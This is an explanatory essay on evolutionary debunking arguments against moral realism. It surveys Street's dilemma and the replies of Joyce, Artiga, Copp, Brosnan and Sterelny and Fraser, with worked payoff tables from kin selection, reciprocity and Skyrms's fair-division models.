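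The rule also implies that relatives' interests can conflict, as the biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1974. Suppose a mother can give her last food to either of two children, and that it would add 0.4 to the elder's expected offspring or 0.6 to the younger's. She is equally related to both, so selection favours feeding the younger. But the elder is related to itself by 1 and to the younger by 1/2, so the food is worth 0.4 to the elder if it eats and 0.3 (half of 0.6) if it shares. Selection therefore favours an elder child who keeps the food. If the mother judges that the elder ought to share and the elder judges that it need not, selection has favoured both judgements, though a realist has to say that at least one of them is false.

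### A duty that pays whether or not it exists

Suppose that the mother can expect two more surviving children later, and that standing guard lowers this to 1.9 because she gathers less food. If a leopard is near, her present child has a 90 percent chance of surviving with a guard and a 50 percent chance without one. If no leopard is near, the child is safe. The first table gives her expected number of surviving children for each belief she could hold about the leopard.

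| | A leopard is near | No leopard is near |
|---|---|---|
| Believes a leopard is near and stands guard | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Believes no leopard is near and gathers food | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Which belief serves her better depends on whether a leopard is near. In the second table, which covers the judgement "I ought to protect my child", a leopard is near in every case.

| | She ought to protect her child | She has no such duty |
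|---|---|---|
| Judges that she ought to and stands guard | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Judges that she need not and gathers food | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The judgement leads to an extra 0.3 children in both columns, so selection would favour it equally strongly whether or not the creatures owe their children protection.

A moral naturalist can object that the second table changes the duty but keeps every natural fact the same. If the duty consists in the fact that the child is in danger and the mother can help, nobody could remove the duty without removing the leopard. The second table would then be the same as the first, and the judgement would be advantageous when it was true. So the table is most damaging to non-naturalists, who think the duty is a further fact beyond the natural ones.

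### Judgements people make and judgements they could have made

Street bases her argument on patterns in what people value. She lists six judgements that are common across times and cultures, then six opposite judgements that people could have made.

| Common judgement | Reversal | Proposed source |
|---|---|---|
| If something helps you survive, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it | Survival |
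| If something helps a relative, that is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it | Kin selection |
| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | We owe more to strangers | Kin selection |
| You should treat people well if they have treated you well | You should harm them | Reciprocity |
| Altruistic people deserve praise and reward | They deserve dislike and punishment | Reciprocity |
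| You should shun or punish people who deliberately harm you | You should seek them out and reward them | Reciprocity |

Kin selection, which Hamilton's rule describes, favours helping relatives, and reciprocity is the exchange of favours between individuals who meet repeatedly. A creature that lived by the reverse of our common judgements about survival and caring for children would run off cliffs and attack its own young, so it would leave few descendants. Street says that if those reversed judgements had been the common ones, they would have been powerful evidence that selection had not greatly influenced human values.

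She also points to chimpanzees, which seem to feel that another chimpanzee's help, such as grooming or support in a struggle over rank, calls for help in return. She thinks selection directly shaped basic tendencies like this one. People can reflect on such a tendency and reject it, but her argument depends only on the claim that their considered judgements would have differed, in loosely corresponding ways, if the basic tendencies had been very different.

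### Bees, lions and ants

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin claimed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became intelligent enough, but that its conscience would not necessarily resemble ours. *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (Mogensen, 2014) quotes a passage in which Darwin imagines people reared under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would then "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

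Hamilton's rule explains the real bees' behaviour. Workers kill the drones, or drive them out to die, after the mating season. A drone that stayed would eat the colony's winter stores and would probably never mate, so the benefit of sparing him is close to zero.

Darwin's example alarmed his Victorian readers. An anonymous critic in the *Edinburgh Review* warned that society would collapse if the doctrine became popular. Frances Cobbe complained in the *Theological Review* that it reduced the moral sense to the "provincial prejudice" of one small world.

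Street also considers lions and social insects. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon accept the killers as mates. If people had evolved like lions, men might feel that killing a rival's children was called for, and women might not hold it against them. If people had evolved like social insects, they might care overwhelmingly about the community and value their own lives only as a means to its welfare.

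A realist can reply that different creatures may have different duties because their circumstances differ. If sparing the drones would starve the hive, killing them might follow from a principle people already accept, such as preventing the greater loss of life. This reply works less well for the lions, because the cubs gain nothing by dying, and a human observer who knew all the facts would still think the cubs had been wronged.

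### The two horns of Street's dilemma

Street then asks how realists think the pressures that shaped people's values are related to moral truths, which they take to be independent of those values. Realists can either deny a connection or assert one.

Suppose selection's influence on moral attitudes has no relation to moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. There are so many possible sets of values that it would be an astonishing coincidence if selection had pushed people towards the true one. A realist who does not believe in such luck has to conclude that most moral judgements are probably mistaken. Street considers whether reflection could correct them, but argues that it has to rely on other judgements that selection has also shaped.

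Street thinks a realist who instead accepts a connection between selection and moral truth must adopt the tracking account, on which our ancestors' moral judgements helped them reproduce because the judgements were true. Realists who favour third-factor explanations deny that this is the only option. But the tracking account is the most direct one, and Street says the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something like it to her. In his version, selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed.

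The tracking account is a claim about human evolution, so Street compares it with a rival evolutionary claim, her adaptive link account. On this account, moral judgements helped our ancestors by connecting circumstances with useful responses. A reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut when an insect lands on it. Similarly, the judgement that one ought to return favours prompts someone who has received help to give help in return. Street thinks judgements do this more flexibly than reflexes but have the same practical role.

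She argues that the adaptive link account is better in three respects.

Mothers who judged that they should protect their children tended to protect them, so more of their children survived. The tracking account adds that this judgement was true independently of anyone's attitudes and that the mothers had grasped this truth. These additions make the account less parsimonious without helping to explain why the children survived.

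The second is clarity. Street points out that many truths are useless to an animal, even though it sounds obvious that knowing the truth helps. Most creatures would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the organ for doing so would use energy. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, and a realist needs to explain what comparable harm comes to an animal that fails to notice a duty, apart from the harm that follows from its behaviour anyway.

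The third is how much each account explains. Street raises three problems for the tracking account:

- The judgements it treats as true are the very ones that would have been useful regardless of their truth, which looks like a remarkable coincidence.
- People have a deep tendency to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than insiders. Many now think this is false, so its truth cannot explain why it spread. The adaptive link account can explain it, because favouring insiders directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it.
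- Nobody thinks that plants matter more than people, or that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. The adaptive link account explains this by pointing out that such judgements would have been useless or harmful. The tracking account can only add that they are false, and plenty of false beliefs are popular.

The bias against outsiders is the hardest of these for a realist to explain away, because its mistakes favour the people who make them and their relatives, as the adaptive link account predicts. A defender of tracking could say that moral judgement, like an antelope's hearing, is accurate on the whole and makes some mistakes, but that alone doesn't explain why the mistakes follow this pattern.

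Street accepts that tracking is the better explanation for factual beliefs, such as those about fires and predators.

### Joyce on the capacity for moral judgement

Street's argument concerns the content of moral judgements, while another version, developed by the philosopher Richard Joyce, concerns people's capacity to make them at all. Levy and Levy (2020) describe and then criticise his hypothesis in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*.

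Joyce notes that people often have to wait for the benefits of cooperation, while selfishness benefits them at once. A hunter who finds honey might know that sharing it will bring him years of goodwill and still eat it all on the spot, much as people who want to lose weight eat cake. If he thinks keeping the honey would be wrong, and feels guilty at the thought, he is more likely to share it. Joyce suggests that selection favoured moral judgement because it protected people from this kind of weakness of will.

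The hunter's belief has this effect whether or not keeping the honey really is wrong. Joyce also thinks intelligent bees could have a moral sense, even if it led them to believe they should kill their brothers.

Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, illustrates this type of worry with someone who believes, only because they took a pill, that Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*. The belief is true, but the person would lose their reason for holding it if they found out about the pill. Street, by contrast, thinks her argument counts against realism rather than against moral beliefs.

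Levy and Levy object that Joyce's reasoning applies well beyond morality. Storing food for the winter, like cooperating, means resisting temptation now for a later benefit, so selection should also have produced a sense that one ought to be prudent, or ought to believe what the evidence supports. If Joyce's argument discredited beliefs about evidence, it would discredit itself, because it relies on scientific evidence. Joyce can answer with a point from Levy and Levy: believing that falling temperatures are a reason to expect bad weather helps people only if falling temperatures do indicate bad weather. That belief seems to pass the test that moral beliefs fail, but this leaves Joyce without an explanation of why cooperation needed a special moral sense.

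### Could moral judgements track the truth and guide behaviour?

Artiga thinks philosophers have dismissed the tracking account too quickly, and he argues that the usual objections to it fail. He does not claim that the account is true, since he would first have to show that there are moral facts.

On parsimony, he points out that Street's dilemma assumes realism in order to challenge it. If moral facts are already assumed to exist, the tracking account doesn't add any new entities. He is right about that, but an explanation can be wasteful even when everything it mentions exists. A mechanic who finds a flat battery has no reason to mention the moon when explaining why a car won't start, even though the moon exists.

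Artiga says that Street's point about clarity repeats an old worry about whether moral facts can cause anything. He compares her to someone who first argues that angels have no effects and then presents the claim that beliefs about angels cannot track angels as a second argument. He adds that realists have answers to the worry about moral facts, including the naturalist's reply that moral facts are natural facts and so have effects.

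Street partly agrees that the problem is old. She ends her paper by saying that the dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian", because any good explanation of people's values that left out independent moral truths would raise it. Naturalists still have to work out which natural facts are the moral ones. Suppose one naturalist identifies goodness with the relief of suffering and another with the success of one's own group. To decide between them, people have to consult moral judgements they already trust, and selection has shaped those judgements.

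Artiga argues that the adaptive link account and the tracking account could both be true. His example is the cockroach, which has hairs at its rear that respond to moving air. When a predator approaches, the hairs set off certain neurons, and the cockroach runs away. To explain why this system evolved, a biologist has to mention both that the neurons often fired when a predator was there and that the cockroach then ran. A cockroach that detected predators and did nothing would gain no advantage. Artiga takes this idea from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which the meaning of a mental state depends on what it evolved to do. He concludes that moral judgements might also have evolved because they were often true and led to useful behaviour.

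This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that guiding behaviour rules out tracking the truth. But the cockroach's neurons track something only because there are predators to track. Street distinguishes registering a fact from prompting a response, though a single neuron may do both in the cockroach. One judgement registers that someone has helped you, and another is that you should help them in return. Selection favours accuracy in the first, but this does not show that the second also represents a fact.

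A defender of Artiga could suggest that "I ought to help him" represents the fact that helping will keep a useful partner, which selection could track. But if this fact is enough to make the judgement true, then the judgement that outsiders deserve worse treatment is also true whenever treating them badly is advantageous, which few realists would accept.

Mogensen also objects to arguments like Joyce's because an evolutionary explanation covers only part of why an animal does something. Black-headed gulls clear broken eggshells from their nests because the white insides attract predators, so gulls that did this in the past lost fewer chicks. A particular gull also clears away a shell because it has just seen one. The two explanations are compatible. Similarly, selection might explain why people can make moral judgements, while an act's wrongness helps explain why someone judges that act to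 be wrong. The debunker can answer that a victim's screams and the onlooker's evolved sympathy already seem to explain the judgement. The realist still has to explain what the act's wrongness adds.

### If basic moral truths could not have been different

The table about the mother's duty suggests a simple way to state the debunking argument. Baker-Hytch, in *Debunking Arguments in Parallel*, calls it the counterfactual formulation:

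1. People would have evolved the same moral dispositions even if the moral facts had been completely different.
2. If someone would still have held a belief had it been false, the belief lacks warrant, meaning whatever turns a true belief into knowledge.
3. Therefore, moral beliefs lack warrant.

The first premise faces a problem if basic moral truths could not have been different. On the standard theory, we assess "if A had been the case, B would have been the case" by considering the possible situations most like our own in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, and the claim counts as true whatever B is. So it is true that if cruelty had been right, people would still have condemned it, and equally true that they would have praised it. We then learn nothing about evolution from the premise. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg thinks the argument fails at the start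 for this reason, and Justin Clarke-Doane has raised a similar objection.

One answer, which Baker-Hytch takes from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, is that people often reason sensibly about impossible situations. For example, materialists argue that if the mind were separate from the body, it would be hard to explain how the two interact. If materialism is a necessary truth, they are describing something impossible, but their argument still makes sense. We can therefore consider the impossible situation most like our own in which cruelty is right. If moral facts cause nothing, everything else in that situation would have happened as it actually did, and people would still have evolved to condemn cruelty.

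The debunker can also give up the counterfactual premise. Suppose a student tosses a coin to decide whether 8,633 is a prime number, and correctly concludes that it isn't. The number is 89 times 97 and could not have been prime, so there is no possible situation in which her belief is false. She was still lucky to be right, because nothing connects the coin to the arithmetic. Baker-Hytch reads Street's argument this way, as the complaint that nothing explains why evolved moral beliefs would match the moral facts.

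This second answer also doesn't rely on the counterfactual argument's other premise, which many philosophers reject. If you were a brain in a vat with perfectly realistic experiences, you would still believe that you weren't one. That premise therefore implies that you don't know you aren't a brain in a vat, and the same kind of doubt easily extends to almost everything else.

But asking for an explanation may cast doubt on mathematics too. Numbers, like non-natural moral facts, seem to cause nothing, and Clarke-Doane argues that the link between evolutionary success and truth is as questionable for mathematical realism as for moral realism. The debunker might say that an ancestor who saw two lions enter a cave and one leave needed to know that one was still inside. This shows that she needed to be right about lions, but it is less clear that she needed to be right about numbers, understood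 as objects that exist independently of anything people count. A debunker who wants to keep mathematical realism therefore has more to explain.

### How good is the evolutionary evidence?

All of these arguments depend on the claim that selection greatly influenced moral judgement. Street presents this claim as well-supported speculation, saying she is confident of its outline but sceptical of the details. Levy and Levy doubt the outline as well.

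They question Joyce's claim that people have a distinct moral sense. Joyce relied on work by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that children of about three already distinguish moral rules, such as those against hurting people, from mere conventions. Later, however, Richard Shweder found that people in India treated many rules about food and clothing as moral, while Americans treated them as conventions. In a 2007 study by Kelly and colleagues, many participants' judgements about whipping and the abuse of prisoners depended on whether an authority had allowed it. Brain scans have not revealed a single moral system either. In 2011, Parkinson and colleagues compared judgements about harm, dishonesty and disgusting acts, and found no brain area that was active in all judgements of moral wrongness but in no other judgements.

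The scans are fairly weak evidence against Joyce, because selection often puts existing parts to new uses, as Levy and Levy acknowledge. The studies of conventions are stronger evidence against him. If people treat rules about clothing as moral, it is harder to maintain that moral judgement evolved specifically to protect cooperation.

Against Street, Levy and Levy make several objections:

- Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed greatly within a few centuries or even decades, which is far too fast for genetic evolution.
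- Street's six judgements may be a biased sample. Many people think that they should avoid meat or protect future generations, which hardly seems to raise their fitness. Few think that it is permissible to kill stepchildren, although that might raise it.
- Nearly every society forbids some kinds of incest and harm, but societies differ widely over which relatives the ban covers and whom people may hurt. In economic experiments across many societies, people also differed in how much they offered to share and what offers they would accept.
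- Models of kin selection and reciprocity explain behaviour rather than belief. Ants help their sisters without judging that they ought to. Hamilton's rule does not even always predict kindness to relatives, as the quarrel over the last of the food shows.

Street has a reasonable answer to the first objection, because she never claimed that selection fixed every moral belief. Opinions about slavery changed quickly, but over the same period parents do not seem to have stopped caring more about their own children than about strangers. She answers the second objection by saying that culture and reflection can lead people away from their evolved tendencies. This is plausible, but if every useful judgement counts as evidence for selection and every useless one is attributed to culture, no list of judgements could count against her. Her claim is not empty, however, because she admits that widespread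 acceptance of the reversals would have refuted it.

The evidence of variation shows that selection did not give people detailed moral rules, but it is less of a problem for the view that selection gave them a general tendency to favour relatives, return favours and resent injuries, which societies could develop in different ways. Levy and Levy themselves say that reciprocity is a common theme across societies. On the gap between behaviour and belief, Street suggests that judgements are more flexible than reflexes. A mother who judges that she must protect her child can fight, hide or call for help, depending on the danger. This flexibility is a reason to think such judgements would be useful, but not direct evidence that selection produced them.

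Street can also appeal to her remark that the dilemma is not distinctly Darwinian. If culture explains moral beliefs without any appeal to moral truth, realists face the same question about culture. Levy and Levy reply that social learning may well be sensitive to truth, so a debunker would need a new argument that it is not. They also think she would lose the support of evolutionary biology, which made the debunking argument seem more serious than older forms of scepticism. But they think realists also need a credible account of where morality came from.

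Mogensen reads the evidence more favourably and thinks it supports the view that people inherited some emotional biases from the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, and that competition between groups shaped moral norms. But he does not think moral beliefs lose their justification merely because selection favoured them for reasons unrelated to their truth. He also denies that realists must reject the coincidence Street describes, and compares it with the puzzle of why the laws of physics happen to permit life.

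Mogensen bases his own debunking argument on Darwin's bees. Whales have horizontal tails and fish have vertical ones, although both kinds work well for swimming. Whales have theirs because they descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down. Mogensen thinks human morality similarly reflects accidents of ancestry. Finding this out is like realising that you hold your political views because of who your parents were. He argues that whether it should make you less confident depends on how much weight you should give to people who disagree with you, and he thinks you cannot simply privilege your own moral intuitions over theirs.

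The imaginary bees matter because evolution could plausibly have produced intelligent creatures with very different values, since those values would have suited their way of life. We can imagine creatures that disagree with us about anything, but it is much harder to see how evolution could have produced intelligent creatures that were usually wrong about where cliffs were.

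## Whether the benefits of cooperation reward true moral beliefs

Intelligent bees might think it right to kill their brothers, but it is harder to imagine intelligent creatures that live by exchanging favours and see nothing wrong with cheating, because cheats lose their partners. Some philosophers therefore suggest that cooperation gives true moral beliefs an evolutionary advantage. If moral facts are partly facts about what makes cooperation work, people who get them wrong should do worse, much like people who misjudge a cliff.

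### When returning a favour pays

Suppose two farmers can help each other at every harvest. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises her neighbour's by 3, so if both help, each gains 2. At any single harvest, though, refusing saves a farmer 1 unit whatever her neighbour does, so if they will never meet again, selection favours refusing.

Now suppose that after each harvest there is a chance w that they will meet at another. A reciprocator helps the first time and afterwards does whatever her neighbour did last time. A defector never helps. Two reciprocators can expect 1/(1 − w) harvests together and gain 2 at each. A defector who meets a reciprocator gains 3 once and then nothing, because the reciprocator stops helping. So a rare defector in a population of reciprocators does worse than they do when

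2/(1 − w) > 3

This holds whenever w, the chance of meeting again, is above one third. More generally, w has to exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

| Chance of meeting again | Reciprocator's total with a reciprocator | Defector's total with a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 3 |

A population of defectors is stable too, since a lone reciprocator loses 1 unit to each neighbour and gets nothing back. If the chance of meeting again is 0.9, reciprocators do better than defectors only if they make up more than one-eighteenth of the population. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton, who analysed this kind of game in 1981, suggested that cooperation among relatives could have started reciprocity.

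Farmers in this situation benefit from knowing how their neighbours will respond. Some people might keep helping whatever happens, and a farmer who mistakes a reciprocator for one of them will lose a good partner. The next table gives her total when the chance of meeting again is 0.9.

| | Her neighbour is a reciprocator | Her neighbour always helps |
|---|---|---|
| Believes she must return favours to keep getting them, and helps | 20 | 20 |
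| Believes the help will continue anyway, and refuses | 3 | 30 |

Which belief serves her better depends on the facts about her neighbour, just as it depended on the facts in the leopard example. Her belief therefore meets the payoff requirement that the judgement "I ought to protect my child" seemed to fail. But it is a belief about what her neighbour will do, and a naturalist still has to connect that belief to morality.

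### Moral truths as norms that make cooperation work

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, try to connect the benefits of cooperation to the truth of moral beliefs. They begin with reputation. People choose whom to hunt, trade or raise children with, and they avoid known cheats. Often the most reliable way to seem fair is to be fair, so people who sincerely accept moral norms usually benefit from doing so.

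As human groups became more complex, people could no longer settle every question about property or family duties as it came up. Habits became expectations that people relied on when making plans, and people resented anyone who broke them. Sterelny and Fraser think the resulting norms were not arbitrary, because some arrangements produce more from cooperation than others. They cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who identified conditions that make it easier for groups to solve shared problems. For example, fishermen can prevent overfishing more easily when they can see one another's catches.

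Sterelny and Fraser then propose that moral truths are facts of this kind. A moral rule is true if it belongs to one of the best available sets of norms for a group, meaning a set that would produce large gains from cooperation and distribute them well enough to last. Different sets may suit groups of different sizes or ways of life, and several may suit the same group. But a whole society can be wrong about which norms these are, so Sterelny and Fraser consider their view a form of realism.

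If the benefits of cooperation reward true moral beliefs, the truth of a norm must also help explain why people accept it. It could do so partly through emotion. A child who shares her food sees that the other child is pleased, feels pleased herself and becomes more willing to share. People whose neighbours follow different norms can also see who has friends to rely on and who is stuck in a feud. Groups with better norms may also outlast or outgrow other groups.

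Sterelny and Fraser apply this to cruelty, and think that people came to accept a rule against it partly because the rule is true. They conjecture that people would have felt differently about cruelty if they had been able to cooperate only where cruel punishment had wide support. This gives Sterelny and Fraser an answer to the debunker who says that our moral beliefs would have been the same whatever the moral facts were. But it also seems to imply that cruel punishment could have been right. They partly accept this, and say in a note that one of the best sets of norms might include taking pleasure in the pain of bullies and freeloaders.

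True moral beliefs could help people recognise partners who will treat them fairly, which is especially valuable where such partners are rare. These beliefs could also help people improve the small groups they belong to. One person willing to confront freeloaders can make a workplace or a club better for everyone in it, including herself. Sterelny and Fraser add that these benefits serve people's interests, which can differ from their fitness. For selection to reward these beliefs, the benefits must also lead to more surviving children.

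### Why the vindication is only partial

Sterelny and Fraser do not claim that this justifies all of ordinary morality. They compare moral belief with ancient Mediterranean astronomy. People around 200 AD were wrong about most of the general facts, including whether the earth is a planet, but they could recognise particular stars and use them to navigate and tell the season. If the sky had behaved differently, they would have noticed and changed what they did.

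Beliefs about witches were not useful in this way. Killing supposed witches did not prevent crop failures, and choosing different victims would not have helped. Sterelny and Fraser think morality is more like astronomy than witch-hunting, though it has elements of both.

People have more reason to share their neighbours' mistakes about morality than their mistakes about astronomy. A sailor gains nothing by agreeing with others about the wrong position of a star. But if a society forbids men to talk to women outside their families, people miss many chances to cooperate, yet a man who breaks the rule will seem strange and unreliable. Others may condemn him merely for thinking the rule is wrong. He therefore has an incentive to accept a rule that Sterelny and Fraser would call false.

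They also accept that norms can show loyalty to a group or serve its elite. They suggest that moral beliefs may have tracked the conditions of cooperation better among small, fairly equal bands of foragers than in the first states, where a few people had much more control over what others were taught. This is a substantial concession because most people in recorded history have lived in states.

### Evidence from 60 societies

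If moral thinking evolved partly to support cooperation, people everywhere should approve of cooperative behaviour. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this prediction for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's possessions.

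They used a sample of 60 well-documented societies that anthropologists had already chosen to represent a wide range of cultures. They searched more than 600 documents about these societies for passages on ethics, and recorded whether each passage described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of anyone.

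Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and approval was about equally common in every region of the world. Dividing disputed resources appeared in only a minority of the societies, which weakens the case for a universal belief in fair shares.

The study is good evidence that approval of cooperation is widespread. But the researchers depended on what visiting ethnographers chose to record, and people may have had views about a behaviour that the records don't mention. The researchers also searched only for the seven behaviours their theory predicted, so the study cannot show how much of a society's morality concerns something else, such as food or sex. A society that admires generosity at home and brutality abroad would count in favour of the theory, because helping one's group and being brave are both on the list.

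The study supports the historical part of Sterelny and Fraser's argument, that morality has a lot to do with cooperation, but even perfect agreement would not show that the shared norms are true.

### Whether facts about cooperation are moral facts

*Morality and evolution 2* (2014), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, accepts that selection can track what makes cooperation work but denies that this amounts to tracking moral facts. A society that values cooperation will probably build better infrastructure and do better science than one in which people look after only themselves. The post describes this as a fact about how people survive, but says survival is not good by definition. It adds that cooperation might reduce the fitness of intelligent reptiles with almost no social life.

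The farmer whose neighbour always helps does best by exploiting her neighbour, but most people would say that she ought to help in return. Sterelny and Fraser can agree that she ought to help, because they judge norms by how well they work for a group, and a norm of exploiting generous people would soon leave few of them to exploit. They think that such opportunities are unusual, and that selection therefore gave people lasting moral commitments instead of making them calculate each time. Still, in this case selection would favour the false belief that she may exploit her neighbour.

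Naturalists can defend identifying moral facts with facts about cooperation by using their usual comparison to water. The discovery that water is H2O explained why water behaves as it does. If facts about cooperation explain why people developed moral norms and what most of those norms have in common, that is a reason to think moral claims were about cooperation all along. The weakness of the comparison is that a debunker can accept the same explanation of moral norms and still deny that anyone ought to follow them.

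The philosopher David Copp develops the idea in more detail in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* He starts from the thought that people who live together need a shared moral code to get along, deal with common difficulties and meet their needs. On his theory, "torture is wrong" is true if the rule "do not torture anyone" belongs to the code that would best enable the society to meet its needs and promote its non-moral values. He originally described this as the code that a society would be rational to choose. He later preferred to leave choice out, partly to avoid having to justify a standard of rational choice as well.

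The theory allows for widespread error. For example, a society may firmly believe that birth control is wrong even though a code permitting it would better serve the society's needs. The theory also makes moral truth relative to societies, which Copp compares to the way an object weighs less on Mars than on Earth. He thinks all societies share the same basic needs, so he expects their justified codes to overlap, but he regards whether any rules are universal as an empirical question.

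Copp used this theory to answer Street's dilemma in 2008. Tizenberg (2015), in *Darwinism and Moral Realism*, explains that Copp combined the adaptive link account with a weaker form of tracking, which he called quasi-tracking. Selection favoured judgements that helped our ancestors to live together, and such judgements tend to come close to a society's best code. They can therefore be roughly accurate even if selection did not favour them for their accuracy. Tizenberg agrees that realism can survive the dilemma, but does not think the society-centred theory justifies quasi-tracking.

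Street replies that if Copp is claiming that people have a reason to follow the best code regardless of their attitudes, he is going beyond his facts about societies and making a further claim about what people ought to do. He then needs to explain how creatures shaped by selection came to get that claim right, and he cannot simply assume that they did while defending the reliability of moral judgement. If he is not claiming this, he has only described which rules help societies, and Street can accept that there are facts about that.

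Street concluded that Copp's view is not realist in the sense her dilemma targets. In a forum comment, Angra Mainyu cites this conclusion to show that some forms of moral realism escape the dilemma. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, objects to Street's requirement that a realist believe in facts about what people have reason to do, full stop. Someone might believe in facts about what people objectively ought to do, and in facts about what they ought to do given their evidence, without believing in a single overall "ought" that combines them. Berker thinks it is a mistake to rule out such views by definition.

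Copp (2010), in *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?*, describes a woman on a crowded bus who sees that a man's wallet is about to fall out of his pocket. She knows that the right thing would be to warn him, but wonders why she shouldn't steal it, since nobody is looking. On the society-centred theory, she can be correct about what is wrong and still ask this question. Copp holds that the question is about how morality relates to rationality, and that the authority of morality does not depend on the answer.

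If Copp is right, selection may have given people some moral knowledge. But Aurelia could have that knowledge and still take the wallet, so Street has a point when she says this is not the sort of realism that worried her. Realists usually want an act's wrongness to be a reason against it even for people who do not care about their society's needs.

### Brosnan's argument from a common cause

The philosopher Kevin Brosnan argued in 2011 that moral beliefs can be correlated with moral facts even if the two are not connected in the way Copp suggests. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm even though it does not cause one, because low pressure causes both.

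Brosnan applies this to the belief that cooperation is good. The belief makes people more likely to help one another. Helping promotes fitness, which explains why the belief spread, and also wellbeing, which is part of what makes cooperation good. If people are more likely to hold a moral belief when it helps their group, and the belief is also more likely to be true when it does, then people are more likely to hold it when it is true, provided that its truth does not otherwise affect whether they hold it.

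For example, suppose that half of all possible moral beliefs help the groups that hold them, and that 70 percent of these helpful beliefs are true, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Suppose also that people adopt 80 percent of the helpful beliefs and 20 percent of the rest. They will then hold 62 percent of the true beliefs and 38 percent of the false ones, even though truth has no direct influence on what they believe.

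Brosnan also denies that moral beliefs would probably be false if they were completely uncorrelated with the truth. A weather vane that has rusted in place and always points west is right whenever the wind comes from the west. Knowing that it is stuck isn't enough to work out how often it is right. We also need to know how often the wind comes from the west. Similarly, we can't work out how many moral beliefs are false without some prior idea of which moral claims are likely to be true.

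Brosnan acknowledges that the argument about the barometer depends on the moral assumption that what promotes wellbeing tends to be good. He thinks this is fair because Street and Joyce accept for the sake of argument that there are moral facts. But one can grant that there are moral facts without granting that they concern wellbeing. Someone who thought that only honour mattered could make a parallel argument for the reliability of beliefs about honour, if those beliefs had also helped groups to survive.

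Even with his assumption, Brosnan shows only that selection may have produced a correlation. In Wilkins and Griffiths's terms, this is selection *of* true moral beliefs, not selection *for* them. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* distinguishes replies to Street in the same way, and argues that replies based on selection *of* reliable moral dispositions are unacceptable in principle. That seems too strong if people have independent grounds for believing that wellbeing is good, though such a reply would then depend mostly on those grounds.

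### Unequal arrangements that last

Suppose cooperation does determine what is morally true. Sterelny and Fraser say that true moral principles are "fair enough to give almost everyone an incentive to continue to cooperate". Principles may not need to be very fair to provide that incentive.

One of the two farmers might demand an extra unit of grain from the other at every harvest and threaten to stop helping if she doesn't get it. If the other farmer hands it over and both continue to help, she gains 1 each time and the farmer who made the threat gains 3. If the chance of meeting again is 0.9, the farmer who gives the grain can expect 10 units in all and the one who takes it 30. The farmer under threat could keep her grain and refuse to help, but she would then gain 3 once and nothing afterwards, so she does better by giving in. Their total expected gain is 40, the same as if they shared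 equally.

This arrangement is stable and wastes nothing, so it seems to meet the definition as well as an equal split does. Sterelny and Fraser also say that the gains must be appropriately distributed. If "appropriately" only means that nobody wants to leave, the unequal arrangement meets this condition as well as the equal one does. If it means more, they need to explain where the extra standard comes from and why selection would have made people sensitive to it.

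In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied how fair division could evolve. In his model, two players have ten slices of cake and each demands a number of them. If the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Players meet at random, and demands that do better than average become more common. Skyrms started 10,000 simulated populations with random mixtures of demands.

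| Final state | Number of populations |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 6,198 |
| Some demand 6 and others 4 | 2,719 |
| Some demand 7 and others 3 | 919 |
| Some demand 8 and others 2 | 163 |
| Some demand 9 and others 1 | 1 |

Equal division was the most common result, but 38 percent of the populations ended up with a mixture of greedy and modest players. A simpler version with three possible demands (a third, a half or two thirds of the cake) shows why such mixtures last. When half the players are greedy and half are modest, a greedy player gets two thirds of the cake half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of one third. A modest player always gets one third. A newcomer who demands half gets it only when she meets a modest player, so she averages a quarter and her strategy dies out. The mixture therefore persists, even though everyone would get half if they all demanded it.

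Skyrms then allowed players to meet their own kind more often than chance would predict. Suppose that a fifth of all meetings are between players with the same strategy, and the rest are random. The mix of greedy and modest players adjusts so that a newcomer who demands half still meets a modest player half the time, but she now also meets someone like herself a fifth of the time. She gets half the cake in 70 percent of her meetings and averages 0.35 of a cake, slightly more than one third. Fair division can now spread, and Skyrms found that it took over from any mixture that included some fair players.

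Naturalists can use this result because people often interact with relatives, and with neighbours who learned the same customs, so pairing is rarely random. Partner choice may also bring fair people together. But Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny pointed out that greedy players do best by seeking out modest players and avoiding one another, and that such pairing helps greed to last.

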